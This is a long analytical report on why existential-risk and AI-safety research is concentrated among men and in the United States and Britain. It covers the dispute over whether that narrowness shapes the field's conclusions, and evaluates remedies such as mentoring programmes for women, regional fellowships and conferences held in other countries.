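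The conferences may be as much a result of the concentration as a cause of it, because institutes tend to hold events where their staff are. A study of a conference that moves between countries could test whether location itself matters. If the number of researchers publishing on the subject rose in each host country after the conference, with no similar rise in countries that had not yet hosted it, the conference probably helped.

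Personal contacts are better documented, at least for the founding of organisations. Savulescu told Bostrom about Martin's plans, Ó hÉigeartaigh went from FHI to CSER, Tallinn helped to found both CSER and FLI, and Sandberg joined ALLFED's board. FHI's AI governance team, once its largest, left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. After FHI moved offices that year, it shared a building with several non-profits, and the lunch room was meant to get their staff talking.

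These examples show how a new organisation can inherit people and ideas from an older one nearby. They are weaker evidence about ordinary hiring, because founders in every field know each other and histories record the introductions that worked. Researchers could ask employers how each candidate, hired or not, heard of the job and whether anyone at the organisation had recommended them. If recommended candidates were hired more often than others with similar qualifications, and most recommendations went to people already in the two countries, personal contacts would be helping to keep the field there.

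### What Sundaram, Maas and Beard wrote in 2022

Researchers at CSER raised the problem before the bibliometric review measured it. In *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, Sundaram, Maas and Beard (2022) ask how the field should define itself as it grows. Their sixth question is how diverse the field is and how greater diversity could help it. They draw on published work and their own experience, and try to explain why people might reasonably answer differently, not to settle the question. They treat representation and accountability as open debates that are becoming more urgent.

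Jehn and colleagues cite the 2022 article by Sundaram and colleagues on the consequences of having so few institutions, and note that the main ones are mostly still those it highlighted. ALLFED, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, CSER and FHI employed many of the most prolific authors. This is some evidence that the concentration has lasted, but it is weaker than it looks because the two articles are only three years apart and a ranking by total publications includes papers from many years earlier. A new institute in São Paulo or Seoul could publish as much as CSER each year and still rank far down the list.

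### Accidents of founding and forces that still operate

Some of the pattern is accidental. If Martin had given the money to a university in another country, or Price had shared a taxi with someone else, the field might have centred elsewhere. But these accidents happened to people at rich, famous universities with wealthy graduates and staff who were free to take up unusual subjects. Another donor might well have chosen Harvard or Stanford, so chance probably explains the choice of Oxford better than the choice of a leading English-speaking university.

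The locations of new institutions are a better guide to what influences location today than the locations of all institutions. Suppose a field starts with ten institutes, all in the United States and Britain, and 40 more open later. If only the founding was unusual, and 30% of the new institutes open in the two countries, as in comparable fields, the two countries end up with 22 of the 50 institutes, or 44%. If something still draws institutes there, and 70% of the new ones open in the two countries, they end up with 38, or 76%. The 30% and 70% are invented. A real analysis would compare the two countries' share of recent foundings with their share in neighbouring fields, such as disaster research or AI.

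A high share of new institutes in the United States and Britain could still be a product of history if former staff of the older centres founded most of them close to home. If institutes whose founders had never worked at an existing centre also clustered in these countries, funding, universities or the AI industry would be more likely explanations than contacts inherited from the older centres.

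Changes in the movement's membership fit a mixture of both explanations. The American and British share of EA Survey respondents fell in earlier years, as expected if the movement was spreading from where it began. Since 2022 the decline seems to have slowed or stopped. Present-day forces could be holding the share up, but the slowdown covers only one interval between surveys, and changes in who answered could also explain it.

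Another way to investigate is to trace where former staff of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) went after it closed and ask what other offers they had. FHI had recently had about 40 staff when Oxford's philosophy faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020. The faculty closed it on 16 April 2024, and FHI said in a closing statement that its former members would continue their work in Oxford and elsewhere in the world. If those who were free to live in several countries mostly chose London or San Francisco because the jobs were there, the field would probably have stayed concentrated whatever happened at Martin's dinner.

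## The dispute over whether a narrow field reaches narrow conclusions

Existential-risk research is concentrated among men and in two countries, which matters more if it affects what researchers conclude. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that a small and unrepresentative group had built its own values into the definition of existential risk, and that these values influenced which dangers and remedies the field took seriously. Defenders of the field reply that whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who makes it. The evidence on the dispute is mostly indirect. Men and women tend to choose different topics within the field, but men and women already committed to it give existential risk similar priority.

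### The argument of "Democratising Risk"

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at FHI in Oxford and Luke Kemp at CSER in Cambridge when they wrote the paper. They call the field's founding outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and say it combines three beliefs. Transhumanism values technologically enhanced forms of human life. Total utilitarianism aims for the greatest sum of well-being, so creating more happy people counts as a gain. Strong longtermism holds that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the far future.

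Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology, it would have suffered an existential catastrophe under this definition. The definition puts extinction in a nuclear war in the same category.

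Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share this outlook. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were male. Neither figure measures what the general public believes, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked.

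Cremer and Kemp argue that the assumptions affect practical advice. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* rates AI as the largest existential risk of the next 100 years, but recommends research on making advanced AI safe instead of delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp note that the field is more willing to halt dangerous research in biology. They suggest that this may be because advanced AI, unlike risky experiments on viruses, is central to the techno-utopian future. Bostrom has also written about worldwide surveillance as a protection against dangerous inventions, and they warn that governments could use this work to justify authoritarian powers.

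To show how dominant the approach is, they report that two of Bostrom's papers together had 1,046 citations by May 2021, while one of the few alternative frameworks, published in 2018 by three researchers at the University of Copenhagen, had 24. They call this comparison imperfect. Bostrom's papers date from 2002 and 2013, so there was more time for others to cite them. Dividing by the years since publication gives about 39 citations a year for each of Bostrom's papers and 8 for the alternative, which is a much smaller gap but still a large one.

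### How ideas could select people

Cremer and Kemp write that the techno-utopian outlook seems to appeal to the field's main funders. They report that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on AI risks, $99 million to biosecurity and $37 million to other projects on global catastrophic risk. If funders prefer applicants who share their assumptions, those applicants get the jobs and later help choose the next recruits. *How effective altruists ignored risk* (Cremer, 2023) describes existential risk as a field "funded, populated, and driven" by effective altruists.

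Cremer's forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* gives a first-hand account of pressure on critics. Cremer and Kemp's published paper was version 28, and more than 20 people had reviewed it. Some senior scholars tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Cremer did not know whether this fear was justified. Cremer and Kemp also lost friends, collaborators and mentors. A later forum post, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, adds that grant-makers seem to have similar backgrounds and opinions, and that few deep critiques win funding.

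A field's ideas can also affect who joins it, even without hostility to critics, because each risk draws on different disciplines. Suppose a field has about two AI jobs for every biosecurity job, the same ratio as in those grants. If women are 19% of the AI staff, as in computer science, and half of the biosecurity staff, they make up 29% of the field. If the ratio were reversed, they would make up 40%. A belief that AI is the greater danger could therefore reduce the share of women even if every employer hired fairly.

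Cremer and Kemp make four main proposals. The first three are that researchers study the causes of catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different futures, state their moral and factual assumptions openly, and learn from risk assessment in fields such as climate science. The fourth and most important is to recruit people with more varied ways of thinking and let citizens' assemblies judge the field's policy recommendations. In the forum post, Cremer goes further and calls on EA to break up its large funding bodies, protect whistle-blowers and give members some control over grants.

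### The 2023 statement on pluralism

Two years later, a wider group supported some of these ideas. *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman et al., 2023) calls for more varied methods, values and people. Its 18 signatories had attended a workshop organised by FHI and CSER.

Some advocates of a broader field argue mainly that evidence about unprecedented catastrophes is so sparse that several starting assumptions may be equally reasonable, so a field that pursues only one is making a large bet. They also expect disagreement to produce ideas that nobody would have had alone, and a broader community to find more political allies. They want more work from disciplines such as anthropology, archaeology and peace studies, and more opportunities for people outside the United States and northern Europe. They accept that this would take time and money, cause more conflict and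 make it harder to agree on priorities.

Few of the signatories came from the places they wanted to include. Ten listed British or American universities, two listed German ones, and none listed an African or Asian institution. One signatory, Mónica Ulloa Ruiz of the Spanish-language organisation Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, translated the statement into Spanish. Futerman and colleagues also mention a view that departs further from Bostrom's, in which existential risk includes threats to the existence of particular communities and their ways of life, not only to humanity as a whole. They cite a 2020 article by Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury, then at Canadian universities, for this view.

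The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute has also published a statement in favour of a pluralistic field, so the general idea has support beyond the field's critics. There is much less agreement on what pluralism would require.

### Does it matter who makes an argument?

The quality of an argument does not depend on whether the people making it are representative, rich or based in Oxford. Anyone can examine Bostrom's premises and reject them. Cremer and Kemp accept that being unrepresentative does not make an outlook wrong, but they object to relying on one contested outlook when others are available.

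This reply is stronger for questions of fact than for questions of value. The probability that a large asteroid will hit the Earth this century is the same whoever calculates it, but how much risk is acceptable depends on people's values and on who would bear the risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a 2000 paper, made this point about physicists who had assessed whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. It objected to laboratories letting scientists they had chosen decide what risk was acceptable, because those scientists' standards might differ from those of the public or of risk experts.

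*Who is AGI for and who benefits from AGI*, a post on LessWrong, warns that advanced AI systems could take on the values and blind spots of the people who build them, and be hard to change afterwards. One response is to recruit researchers from more varied backgrounds, but a company could also consult the public while keeping the same staff.

A commenter on Cremer's post, writing as Rubi, objected that the paper ignores how hard it is for democratic control to represent future generations, who cannot vote. Rubi also thought that the paper covered too much and that it dismissed, without engaging with it, the case for developing protective technologies first. Cremer and Kemp replied on the same page that the paper should be read like a research agenda, which lists open questions without settling them.

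### Have funders and publishers shut critics out?

Several funders responded to Cremer's post by welcoming criticism. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, offered to help find money for critical work. A representative of Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had warned about upsetting funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, another grant-maker, also expressed interest in paying for critiques.

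The critics have had other opportunities to publish and speak too. An anthology co-edited by SJ Beard of CSER reprinted *Democratising Risk* in 2024. Gideon Futerman argued for more varied methods in *Beyond simple existential risk*, a talk at an EA conference in Rotterdam. Kemp also co-wrote the review by Jehn and colleagues, which Open Philanthropy supported.

These examples show that critics can publish and find support, but not that they have the same chance as other researchers whose work is equally good. A researcher who abandons a critical paper for fear of losing a grant leaves no public record. In the comments on Cremer's post, Rubi argued that funders should be free to stop supporting poor work, and another reader replied that it is hard to separate a judgement of quality from disagreement with the conclusion. Funders could measure how much disagreement affects judgements of quality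 by asking reviewers to score proposals with identical methods, some intended to defend a common assumption and others to challenge it.

### Agreement inside a selected group

Researchers may share assumptions because the assumptions are right, or at least because the work needs some common ground. Someone who sees nothing especially bad about human extinction, for example, is unlikely to spend a career preventing it. But when a field selects people who already agree, their agreement is weak evidence that the shared view is correct.

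Suppose 1,000 people read Bostrom and 200 find the argument convincing. Half of the 200 join the field, along with 8 of the 800 who were not convinced. The field then has 108 members, 93% of whom agree with Bostrom, although 80% of the readers did not. The readers who disagreed could still be wrong. To learn anything from the agreement within the field, one would need to know why the 800 were not convinced, and whether the members had accepted the argument before they joined.

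In the comments under the 2023 statement, John Halstead, who has written on climate change and existential risk, defended some uniformity. Halstead argued that effective altruism (EA) is less than 1% of social movements trying to do good, and that most of the others share a broadly left-wing outlook. Making EA more like them would widen the range of views inside EA but narrow it in the world as a whole. This is a good reason to want some groups with unusual ideas, but it is weaker if one such group receives most of the money for a subject that affects everyone.

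### Would a more mixed membership hold more varied views?

Halstead also objected that general appeals to diversity do not specify which kinds are useful. Opposition to homosexuality and support for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan are popular in some non-Western countries, but the signatories presumably did not want more of either. Futerman agreed that deciding which views to exclude would be hard, but thought the community could work this out over time. Another reader asked how the field, whose members are mostly left-wing, could attract conservatives. Futerman suggested developing a theory of existential-risk reduction from the ideas of Edmund Burke, the 18th-century conservative thinker.

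A field can recruit people of different genders or nationalities who all think alike. In the 2020 EA Survey, highly engaged women and men gave long-term causes similar priority. If effective altruism keeps only people who accept its main ideas, recruiting more women through the same route may have little effect on its conclusions.

A narrow group can also open up a new subject. Food security is the most heavily male cluster in the review by Jehn and colleagues, yet this research, which began in 2015, took the field well beyond its early philosophical debates. This does not show that a more mixed team would have done worse, or that it would not have noticed other problems.

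### Two claims that need different evidence

The field's make-up may influence its conclusions, and its ideas may influence who joins. These are separate claims, though the two effects may reinforce each other. The survey of transhumanists, for example, cannot show whether men developed ideas that appeal mainly to men, or whether the movement recruited from places with few women.

To test the first claim, researchers could randomly assign people with similar training to panels, making some panels more mixed than others, and give every panel the same evidence about a risk. If the mixed panels consistently reached different estimates or recommendations, the group's make-up would be the likely cause. Comparing existing teams is less reliable because they differ in much more than their share of women, including whether they study pandemics or AI.

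To test the second claim, researchers would vary the ideas instead. A university could advertise a course on existential risk to randomly chosen groups of students, describing it to some as a way to protect trillions of future people and to others as a way to protect people alive today. The applications would show whether the first description attracts a narrower group. The results of both tests would matter for recruitment. If ideas affect who joins but a group's make-up has little effect on its conclusions, recruiting a more diverse group might be fairer without changing what the field recommends.

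### Research on diverse groups

Cremer and Kemp support the first claim with work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who used mathematical models to show that a varied group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of individually stronger ones. The problem-solvers in these models differ in how they look for solutions, not in gender or nationality. The result also depends on the models' conditions. Hong and Page write in their title that diverse groups "can" outperform, while Cremer and Kemp write that they "will".

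A simpler calculation shows why variety can help and when it does not. Suppose the true probability of a disaster is 10%, and each group averages its four members' estimates.

| Group | Members' estimates | Average estimate | Average individual error | Error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar members | 14%, 14%, 16%, 16% | 15% | 5 points | 5 points |
| Varied members | 2%, 6%, 14%, 22% | 11% | 7 points | 1 point |
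| Varied members who share a bias | 12%, 18%, 22%, 28% | 20% | 10 points | 10 points |

In general,

(error of the group's average)² = average of the members' squared errors − variance of their estimates.

For the second group this is 60 − 59 = 1. Its members are individually less accurate than the first group's, but their errors mostly cancel out. In the third group everyone errs in the same direction, so averaging does not help. A field made up of people with the same training could resemble the first or third group. Nobody knows the true probability of human extinction, so there is no direct way to check which.

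In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2022) also focus mainly on differences in knowledge and ways of thinking. By this standard, an all-male team of an epidemiologist, an engineer and a historian could be more diverse than a mixed-gender team of three programmers. Gender and nationality matter for accuracy only if they bring different knowledge or assumptions, which is plausible for some questions but not all. Yang and Sandberg add that team members need shared goals and some shared beliefs to work together.

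Studies of real teams give mixed results. *Diversity and team performance* (2017), a blogger's review of the research, at first reported generally positive effects on creativity and problem-solving. After further reading, the blogger became much less certain, removed a study they had misread, and suggested that the benefits might come mostly from intellectual diversity. A speaker quoted by openparliament.ca, which publishes the proceedings of Canada's parliament, was more confident, saying there was good psychological and social evidence that a range of perspectives helps researchers find the truth, and that diversity also makes their results more trusted. Greater public trust could be valuable even if the results stayed the same.

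Futerman gave an example from existential risk in the comments under the 2023 statement. Futerman thought that if the same community had been actively discussing both geoengineering and AI, it would have considered pausing AI development much earlier. This is a guess, and it concerns a mix of subjects rather than of genders or countries. The field did eventually take up the idea while women's share of EA Survey respondents stayed roughly flat, so its conclusions can evidently change without much change in its membership.

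### Which risks different groups put first

Men and women in and around the field differ more in the topics they choose than in how they rate extinction risks. Women applying to MATS leaned towards governance, and the dozen or so women in AE Studio's survey leaned towards coexisting with AI rather than controlling it. But men and women in YouGov's poll were about equally likely to name AI as a cause of extinction. A field with more women might therefore do more work on governance without becoming more or less worried about extinction.

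There is less evidence on differences between countries. Jehn and colleagues cite a study of the United Nations digital library in which 69% of mentions of existential hazards were about nuclear war. Their own review found that publications on existential and global catastrophic risk emphasised AI most, followed closely by climate change, and that nuclear war did not form its own cluster. The UN, which represents nearly every country, has therefore focused on different dangers than a field based mostly in two countries. But nationality is only one possible reason. The UN has dealt with nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and researchers who study nuclear war have their own literature, which rarely uses the field's terms.

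International statements on AI safety, such as the 2026 Singapore Consensus, do not settle the question either, because people can sign the same list of research areas while disagreeing about which should come first. Rankings are more informative. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 international experts, a type of survey that usually repeats its questions and shows participants the group's answers between rounds. Comparing experts in the same discipline across regions would help separate the effect of country from that of training. First-round answers would be best for this comparison, because later answers may converge as participants see what others think.

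## Mentoring, targeted funding and venues as remedies

Efforts to widen participation in existential-risk and AI-safety research include mentoring for women, fellowships in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and events outside the United States and Britain. Most of the programmes are small, with 10 to 40 participants a round. They report mainly participants' ratings and where some participants went next, so it is hard to tell how many would have entered the field anyway. Randomised trials in economics and engineering suggest that mentoring can help women publish more and stay in a field, but there does not seem to have been a similar trial in AI safety.

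### Matching each remedy to a cause

In their review, Jehn and colleagues briefly discuss remedies for the gender and geographic gaps and make further proposals about conferences and journals. They do not estimate what any of these would cost or achieve. Each proposal would work only if the problem it addresses is an important cause of the gaps.

| Recommendation | Cause it would address | When it would do little |
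|---|---|---|
| Targeted mentoring | Newcomers lack advice, contacts and role models | People leave for reasons a mentor cannot change |
| Links to fields with a better gender balance | The field recruits from male-dominated disciplines | Women from other disciplines join but do not stay |
| Regional research hubs | Jobs are in a few cities, and moving there is difficult | Hubs train people but have no jobs for them |
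| Money for researchers outside the leading countries | Funders favour people and places they know | Few people there want to do the work |
| Conferences in other countries | Travel and visas keep people from making contacts | The usual speakers fly in and fly out |
| A free open-access journal | Research is scattered and hard to find | Authors keep posting on forums |
| Research on the imbalance itself | Nobody knows which causes matter most | Funders and employers ignore the results |

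Recruiting from disciplines with more women could raise their share even if nothing else changed, as the worked example with MATS's percentages showed. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from the biological and social sciences into AI safety, already recruits this way. Its 2024 retrospective reports that six of eight mentors rated the outcomes at 7 out of 10 or higher, so the fellows' unusual backgrounds do not seem to have deterred mentors. Comparing its applicants with those of MATS would show whether it also attracts more women.

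### Athena, a mentoring programme for women

Claire Short, a former MATS fellow, launched Athena to bring more women and people of other marginalised genders into technical AI safety research. *Announcing Athena* (Short, 2023) lists obstacles women may face, including bias, family obligations, isolation and unwanted romantic approaches from colleagues. Applicants needed some research or technical experience and interviewed with Short and another researcher.

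In the first round, in 2024, 13 fellows worked with 12 mentors for two months, starting with a week together in Oxford. Each fellow was due to meet a mentor for an hour a week. Lightspeed Grants paid part of what Short asked for, and Short's funding page also lists a $20,000 donation. The programme has since grown to ten weeks. Fellows in Athena's *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women* are expected to work at least 20 hours a week, mostly remotely.

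Larks, who had also criticised FJehn's ranking of prolific authors, checked the four sources that the launch post cited in support of the programme. Two were studies without control groups, one of seven women on a software engineering course and the other a survey of 74 participants in a programme for women in science. The third was a magazine article with examples of male scientists overlooking women's needs, such as in drug testing, which has little bearing on interpreting neural networks. The fourth was a quotation from Oxfam with no supporting evidence. Larks said the case would have been stronger if Short had simply argued that some women prefer programmes for women.

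In the comments under the launch post, Short regretted having emphasised those studies and said the programme was based mainly on interviews with women in alignment and EA, which had shown recurring problems. Short added that a shortage of good studies does not mean the problems are absent. This is true, but interviews about problems are not evidence that mentoring solves them.

Another reader argued more simply that AI safety needs every capable person it can get, so it loses out if some stay away because they feel unwelcome. This argument holds even if mixed teams do not have better ideas. A woman with five years in AI safety research agreed, and also agreed with Larks that the studies were weak. She wrote that, for a while, every senior researcher she approached about mentoring on a project seemed to try to date her instead, then avoided her when she refused. An organised programme could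 help with this problem, because fellows would not have to approach potential mentors privately.

The results of the first round are encouraging but weak. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asked on Athena's funding page how much difference the programme had made, since fellows who went on to MATS might have got in anyway. Short replied for Athena that survey responses had been positive but that it had not asked fellows this directly. On the closest question, 10 of the 12 respondents said they believed Athena "will offer distinctive advantages" that they could not find elsewhere. Because the question was worded in the future tense, their answers may reflect hopes rather than experience.

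Athena is also too small to change the field's gender balance by itself. If a field has *N* members and women's share is *s*, the number of extra women it needs to reach a share of *t* is

*x* = *N*(*t* − *s*)/(1 − *t*).

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 people, raising women's share from 20% to 30% would require adding 143 women. At 13 a year, this would take 11 years, even if they all stayed and none would have joined without the programme. Larger programmes could add women faster. MATS's *Summer 2025* records 98 fellows in one cohort, and MATS is moving to three cohorts a year. Raising women's share of about 300 annual places by ten percentage points would admit 30 more women and 30 fewer men each year. Athena may still help indirectly if its fellows later apply to MATS.

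### Mentoring within effective altruism

Epoch AI's *Epoch and FRI Mentorship Program Summer 2023* offered women, non-binary people and transgender people guidance in forecasting AI progress. It had six mentors, three from Epoch AI and three from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Magnify Mentoring, which supports women and other under-represented groups in EA more broadly, advised on the programme. Epoch AI's announcement does not report the programme's effects.

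Participants in the Rotterdam discussion reported by Bakker and Bos also suggested mentoring, as well as small support groups for women, more female keynote speakers, a friendlier welcome for newcomers and training for discussion leaders. Some proposed banning men from asking women out while letting women ask men. In the London attendance records, nearly as many women as men came to a first event, so measures that affect whether newcomers return probably deserve priority.

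A local group could test one of these measures cheaply by randomly choosing half of the women who come to a first event and having an existing member contact them before the next one. The group would need about 240 women in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in women's return rate from London's 20% to the men's 31%. EA London had 601 female attendees in less than two years, so a large group, or several small ones working together, could reach that number.

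### Randomised trials in other fields

The best-known trial of mentoring for academics comes from economics. The American Economic Association's committee on the status of women runs workshops in which senior economists advise small groups of female assistant professors. The workshops had more applicants than places, so the committee chose participants at random, which created a fair comparison group. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) found that after five years, the women who attended in 2004 had on average three more publications and 0.4 more major federal grants than those not selected. They were also 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a top journal. A 2020 follow-up found that attendees were more likely to have stayed in academia and to have tenure at a highly ranked institution.

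This is much stronger evidence than participants' ratings, but the trial tested mentoring for women who already had research jobs. It supports mentoring as a way to help women publish and stay, but is weaker evidence on whether a programme like Athena can bring women into a field. The trial also measured benefits to participants, and the gain for women as a group would be smaller if some participants won jobs or grants that other women would otherwise have had.

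In *Female peer mentors early in college increase women's positive academic experiences and retention in engineering*, Dennehy and Dasgupta (2017) randomly assigned 150 new female engineering students to have a female mentor, a male mentor or no mentor. After a year, all the women with female mentors were still studying engineering, compared with 89% of those with no mentor and 82% of those with male mentors. Each group had about 50 women, so the difference between having a female mentor and having none is only five or six students. The mentors were older students, so the results may not carry over to professional researchers.

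If the mentor's gender does matter, the shortage of senior women in alignment is a practical problem. Asking those few women to mentor every female newcomer would leave them less time for research than their male colleagues have. Mentors from neighbouring fields with more women could help, especially with career advice that does not require knowledge of the latest alignment research.

### Programmes in Africa, Asia and Latin America

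Regional programmes range from short courses to paid research posts. In Cape Town, AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month research fellowship from January to April 2026, with funding and research oversight from the Cooperative AI Foundation. In Manila, WhiteBox Research trains young people in interpretability part-time over five months. AI Safety East Africa, a volunteer group, teaches introductory courses in technical safety and governance. The table compares these programmes with MATS.

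| Programme | Applicants | Admitted | Cost per place | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Town fellowship, 2026 | Over 1,000 | 10 | About $20,500 | Fellows presented their research to more than 80 guests |
| WhiteBox Research, first cohort, 2024 | 53 | 13 | About $5,600 from its first grants | 10 went on to the research phase |
| AI Safety East Africa, 2025 | Over 150 | 40 | No outside funding | 22 finished |
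| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | About $30,000 for stipend and computing, at autumn 2026 rates | Not comparable yet |

The Cape Town figures show strong demand, though not necessarily from Africa. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the ten fellows came from two African countries, South Africa and Sudan, and six others: China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. This mix fits the two aims in AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, which are to give Africans a way into the field and to offer a cheaper base to foreign researchers who struggle to get visas elsewhere. A hub can achieve the second aim while doing little for the first, so its organisers should report results for each separately.

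ILINA, based in Kenya, recruits only Africans. It combines a 12-week seminar, held in Nairobi and online, with a research project lasting about three months. In its 2024 call for applications, ILINA offered fellows $3,500 each and mentioned former participants who had gone on to other fellowships, such as one at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but did not say how many. Open Philanthropy granted ILINA's organiser, Cecil Abungu, $294,000 for a research fellowship for students in English-speaking Africa. In a later funding request, ILINA sought money to raise the stipend to $12,000, in line with other fellowships. A larger stipend could let people apply who have families to support or would have to give up a job, but the same budget would then pay for fewer than a third as many fellows.

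A regional programme can also change which questions researchers ask. Topics for the fifth round of ILINA's fellowship include how European AI law will affect poorer countries and which dangers from advanced AI are specific to those countries. An African researcher who joined a laboratory in San Francisco would probably have fewer chances to work on these questions.

In Southeast Asia, AI Safety Asia works mainly on policy. Its pilot scheme is a 12-week fellowship for junior researchers and government staff, starting with the Philippines and Indonesia (Civic Tech Field Guide, *AISA Governance Academy*, 2025). *AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) based its recommendations for the region partly on six round-table discussions organised by AI Safety Asia. Programmes like these could influence government decisions without increasing author counts.

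Latin American programmes address language as well as distance. Carreras con Impacto runs a mentoring programme for Spanish speakers, who spend at least ten hours a week for 14 weeks on a project about AI, biosecurity, nuclear conflict or global development. It publishes the projects in both Spanish and English, so participants can work in their own language and still reach readers abroad. Miguel Alvarado reports from the programme's evaluation that 63.6% of participants would not otherwise have learned about global catastrophic risks or about how to choose between causes. This figure comes closer than most to answering Nanda's question, but learning about a subject is not the same as starting a career in it, and people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done.

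ENAIS ran an online introduction to AI safety in Spanish in February and March 2026, led by one person in Mexico and one in Spain. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) records a $77,000 grant for a six-month scholarship programme at the University of Buenos Aires, for people who already have technical training. The students work with researchers at the university, which could create a local group that outlasts the grant. *LATAM Research Fellowship* proposes 12 weeks of mentoring, on the hypothesis that Latin America has a lot of untapped talent. The number of strong applicants would be an early test of this hypothesis.

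### What regional programmes have measured

A November 2024 camp for students in South Africa surveyed its participants before and after. The number who saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier to entering AI safety fell from 15 to eight, while the number worried about funding rose from five to ten. Condor Camp had 24 participants, although its percentages imply 25. A third of them later applied for entry-level positions, and about two reached the later stages of selection.

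The increased worry about money may be a sign of progress, since people who have learned what the work involves start to think about how to live on it. It also suggests that training alone would not be enough for many of them. But the survey had no comparison group, and participants knew what the organisers hoped to hear.

WhiteBox Research set itself more demanding goals and published forecasts for them. In mid-2024 its three staff gave a 75% chance that, by the end of the year, at least one fellow would win a place in another AI safety programme, a job or a grant that the fellow would not have got without WhiteBox. They gave a 54% chance that fellows would solve, or make substantial progress on, at least four open problems in interpretability by the end of September. Stating goals in advance stops an organisation from choosing its measure of success afterwards, but someone still has to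 judge what a fellow would have achieved without its help.

The same organisation's selection process could limit whom it reaches. Applicants solved visual puzzles, wrote essays on alignment and did coding problems that were hard even with help from GPT-4, a leading AI model at the time. Tan, a co-founder, reports that those accepted included a silver medallist from the International Olympiad in Informatics. Such a talented group may do well regardless of the programme, so without a comparison group, a programme's effect is harder to detect the more selective it is.

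### Money for researchers outside the leading countries

Much of the money for the regional programmes comes from funders in the United States and Britain. Open Philanthropy's three grants to ILINA, AI Safety Argentina and AI Safety South Africa total $488,000. AI Safety South Africa received $117,000 of that for general support, and the British government's AI Security Institute gave it another $134,000 for research on testing AI models. The three Open Philanthropy grants are only examples, but its largest grant to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford was far larger, at £13.3 million.

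These grants weaken the claim that funders will not support people elsewhere. But they went to organisers already in touch with the field's funders, so they do not show that an unknown researcher in Lagos or Lima would have the same chance. A fund reserved for such researchers would help most if reviewers could judge proposals without knowing the applicant, and if the application form were available in other languages.

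Short grants can also keep a programme fragile. AI Safety East Africa's founders paid for its first year themselves, then asked for between $500 and $5,000, warning that the group might become inactive without money. A grant that small could make a large difference, but it would not pay anyone a salary, so organisers with no other income would still have to stop.

### Remote fellowships

Remote programmes avoid most problems with visas and moving costs. The largest is SPAR, a part-time fellowship run by Kairos that matches newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. In autumn 2025 it had 309 participants working on 80 projects, about 30 times as many people as the Cape Town fellowship.

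People who take part remotely may learn less and make fewer contacts. PIBBSS fellows who worked in a shared London office for AI safety researchers said it was better than working from home or from an office outside the field. This opinion comes from people who were able to come to London, so it isn't evidence about those who could not. Several programmes compromise by bringing participants together for a week and then supervising them online. That week can be the hardest part to attend for people who need a visa even for a short stay.

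### Conferences in other countries

The main conferences on existential risk take place at Stanford and Cambridge. Holding more of them elsewhere would help only if attending a conference helps a researcher's career. Hurricane Isaac provided a good test of this in 2012, when it forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting at the last minute. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2020) compared papers due to be presented there with papers from other years and from a similar conference that went ahead. Presenting a paper led to 17 to 26 more downloads over the next 15 months. The effect was larger for researchers early in their careers and at less prestigious universities, the people conferences elsewhere would aim to reach.

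Holding an event in a country does not ensure that its speakers come from there. AI Safety Asia planned a 55-minute session for ministers at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, on coordinating government responses to AI emergencies. Its funding request listed confirmed speakers from Singapore and Tajikistan, and a keynote by Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The session and its follow-up would cost $60,000, nearly as much as three Cape Town fellowships. The spending could be good value if it changed government policy, but it would do little for young researchers who did not attend.

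African researchers have proposed a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) has 25 authors, including Abungu of ILINA. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) summarises its proposals, which include the forum and tests of AI systems in more than 25 African languages. The forum could let researchers from different African countries meet without travelling to Europe or America, provided it had money for their travel, since flights and visas within Africa can also be expensive and slow.

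### The International AI Safety Report's panel

Changing how members are selected can quickly change a group's geography, as shown by the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, which reviews evidence on the risks of advanced AI. For the first full edition, in January 2025, 30 governments, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated experts to the panel. Each country had one nominee, so the United States and Britain together held two of the 30 national places, or 7%, compared with about 60% of publications on global catastrophic risk. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines also had one place each.

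This gives researchers in those countries a chance to raise subjects that others might neglect. According to SAMENA Trends (2025), the subjects of the Philippines' contributions included the effect of automation on jobs in developing economies and the gap between countries in AI research and development. The finished report has a section on that gap, though it might have included one without the Philippines' input.

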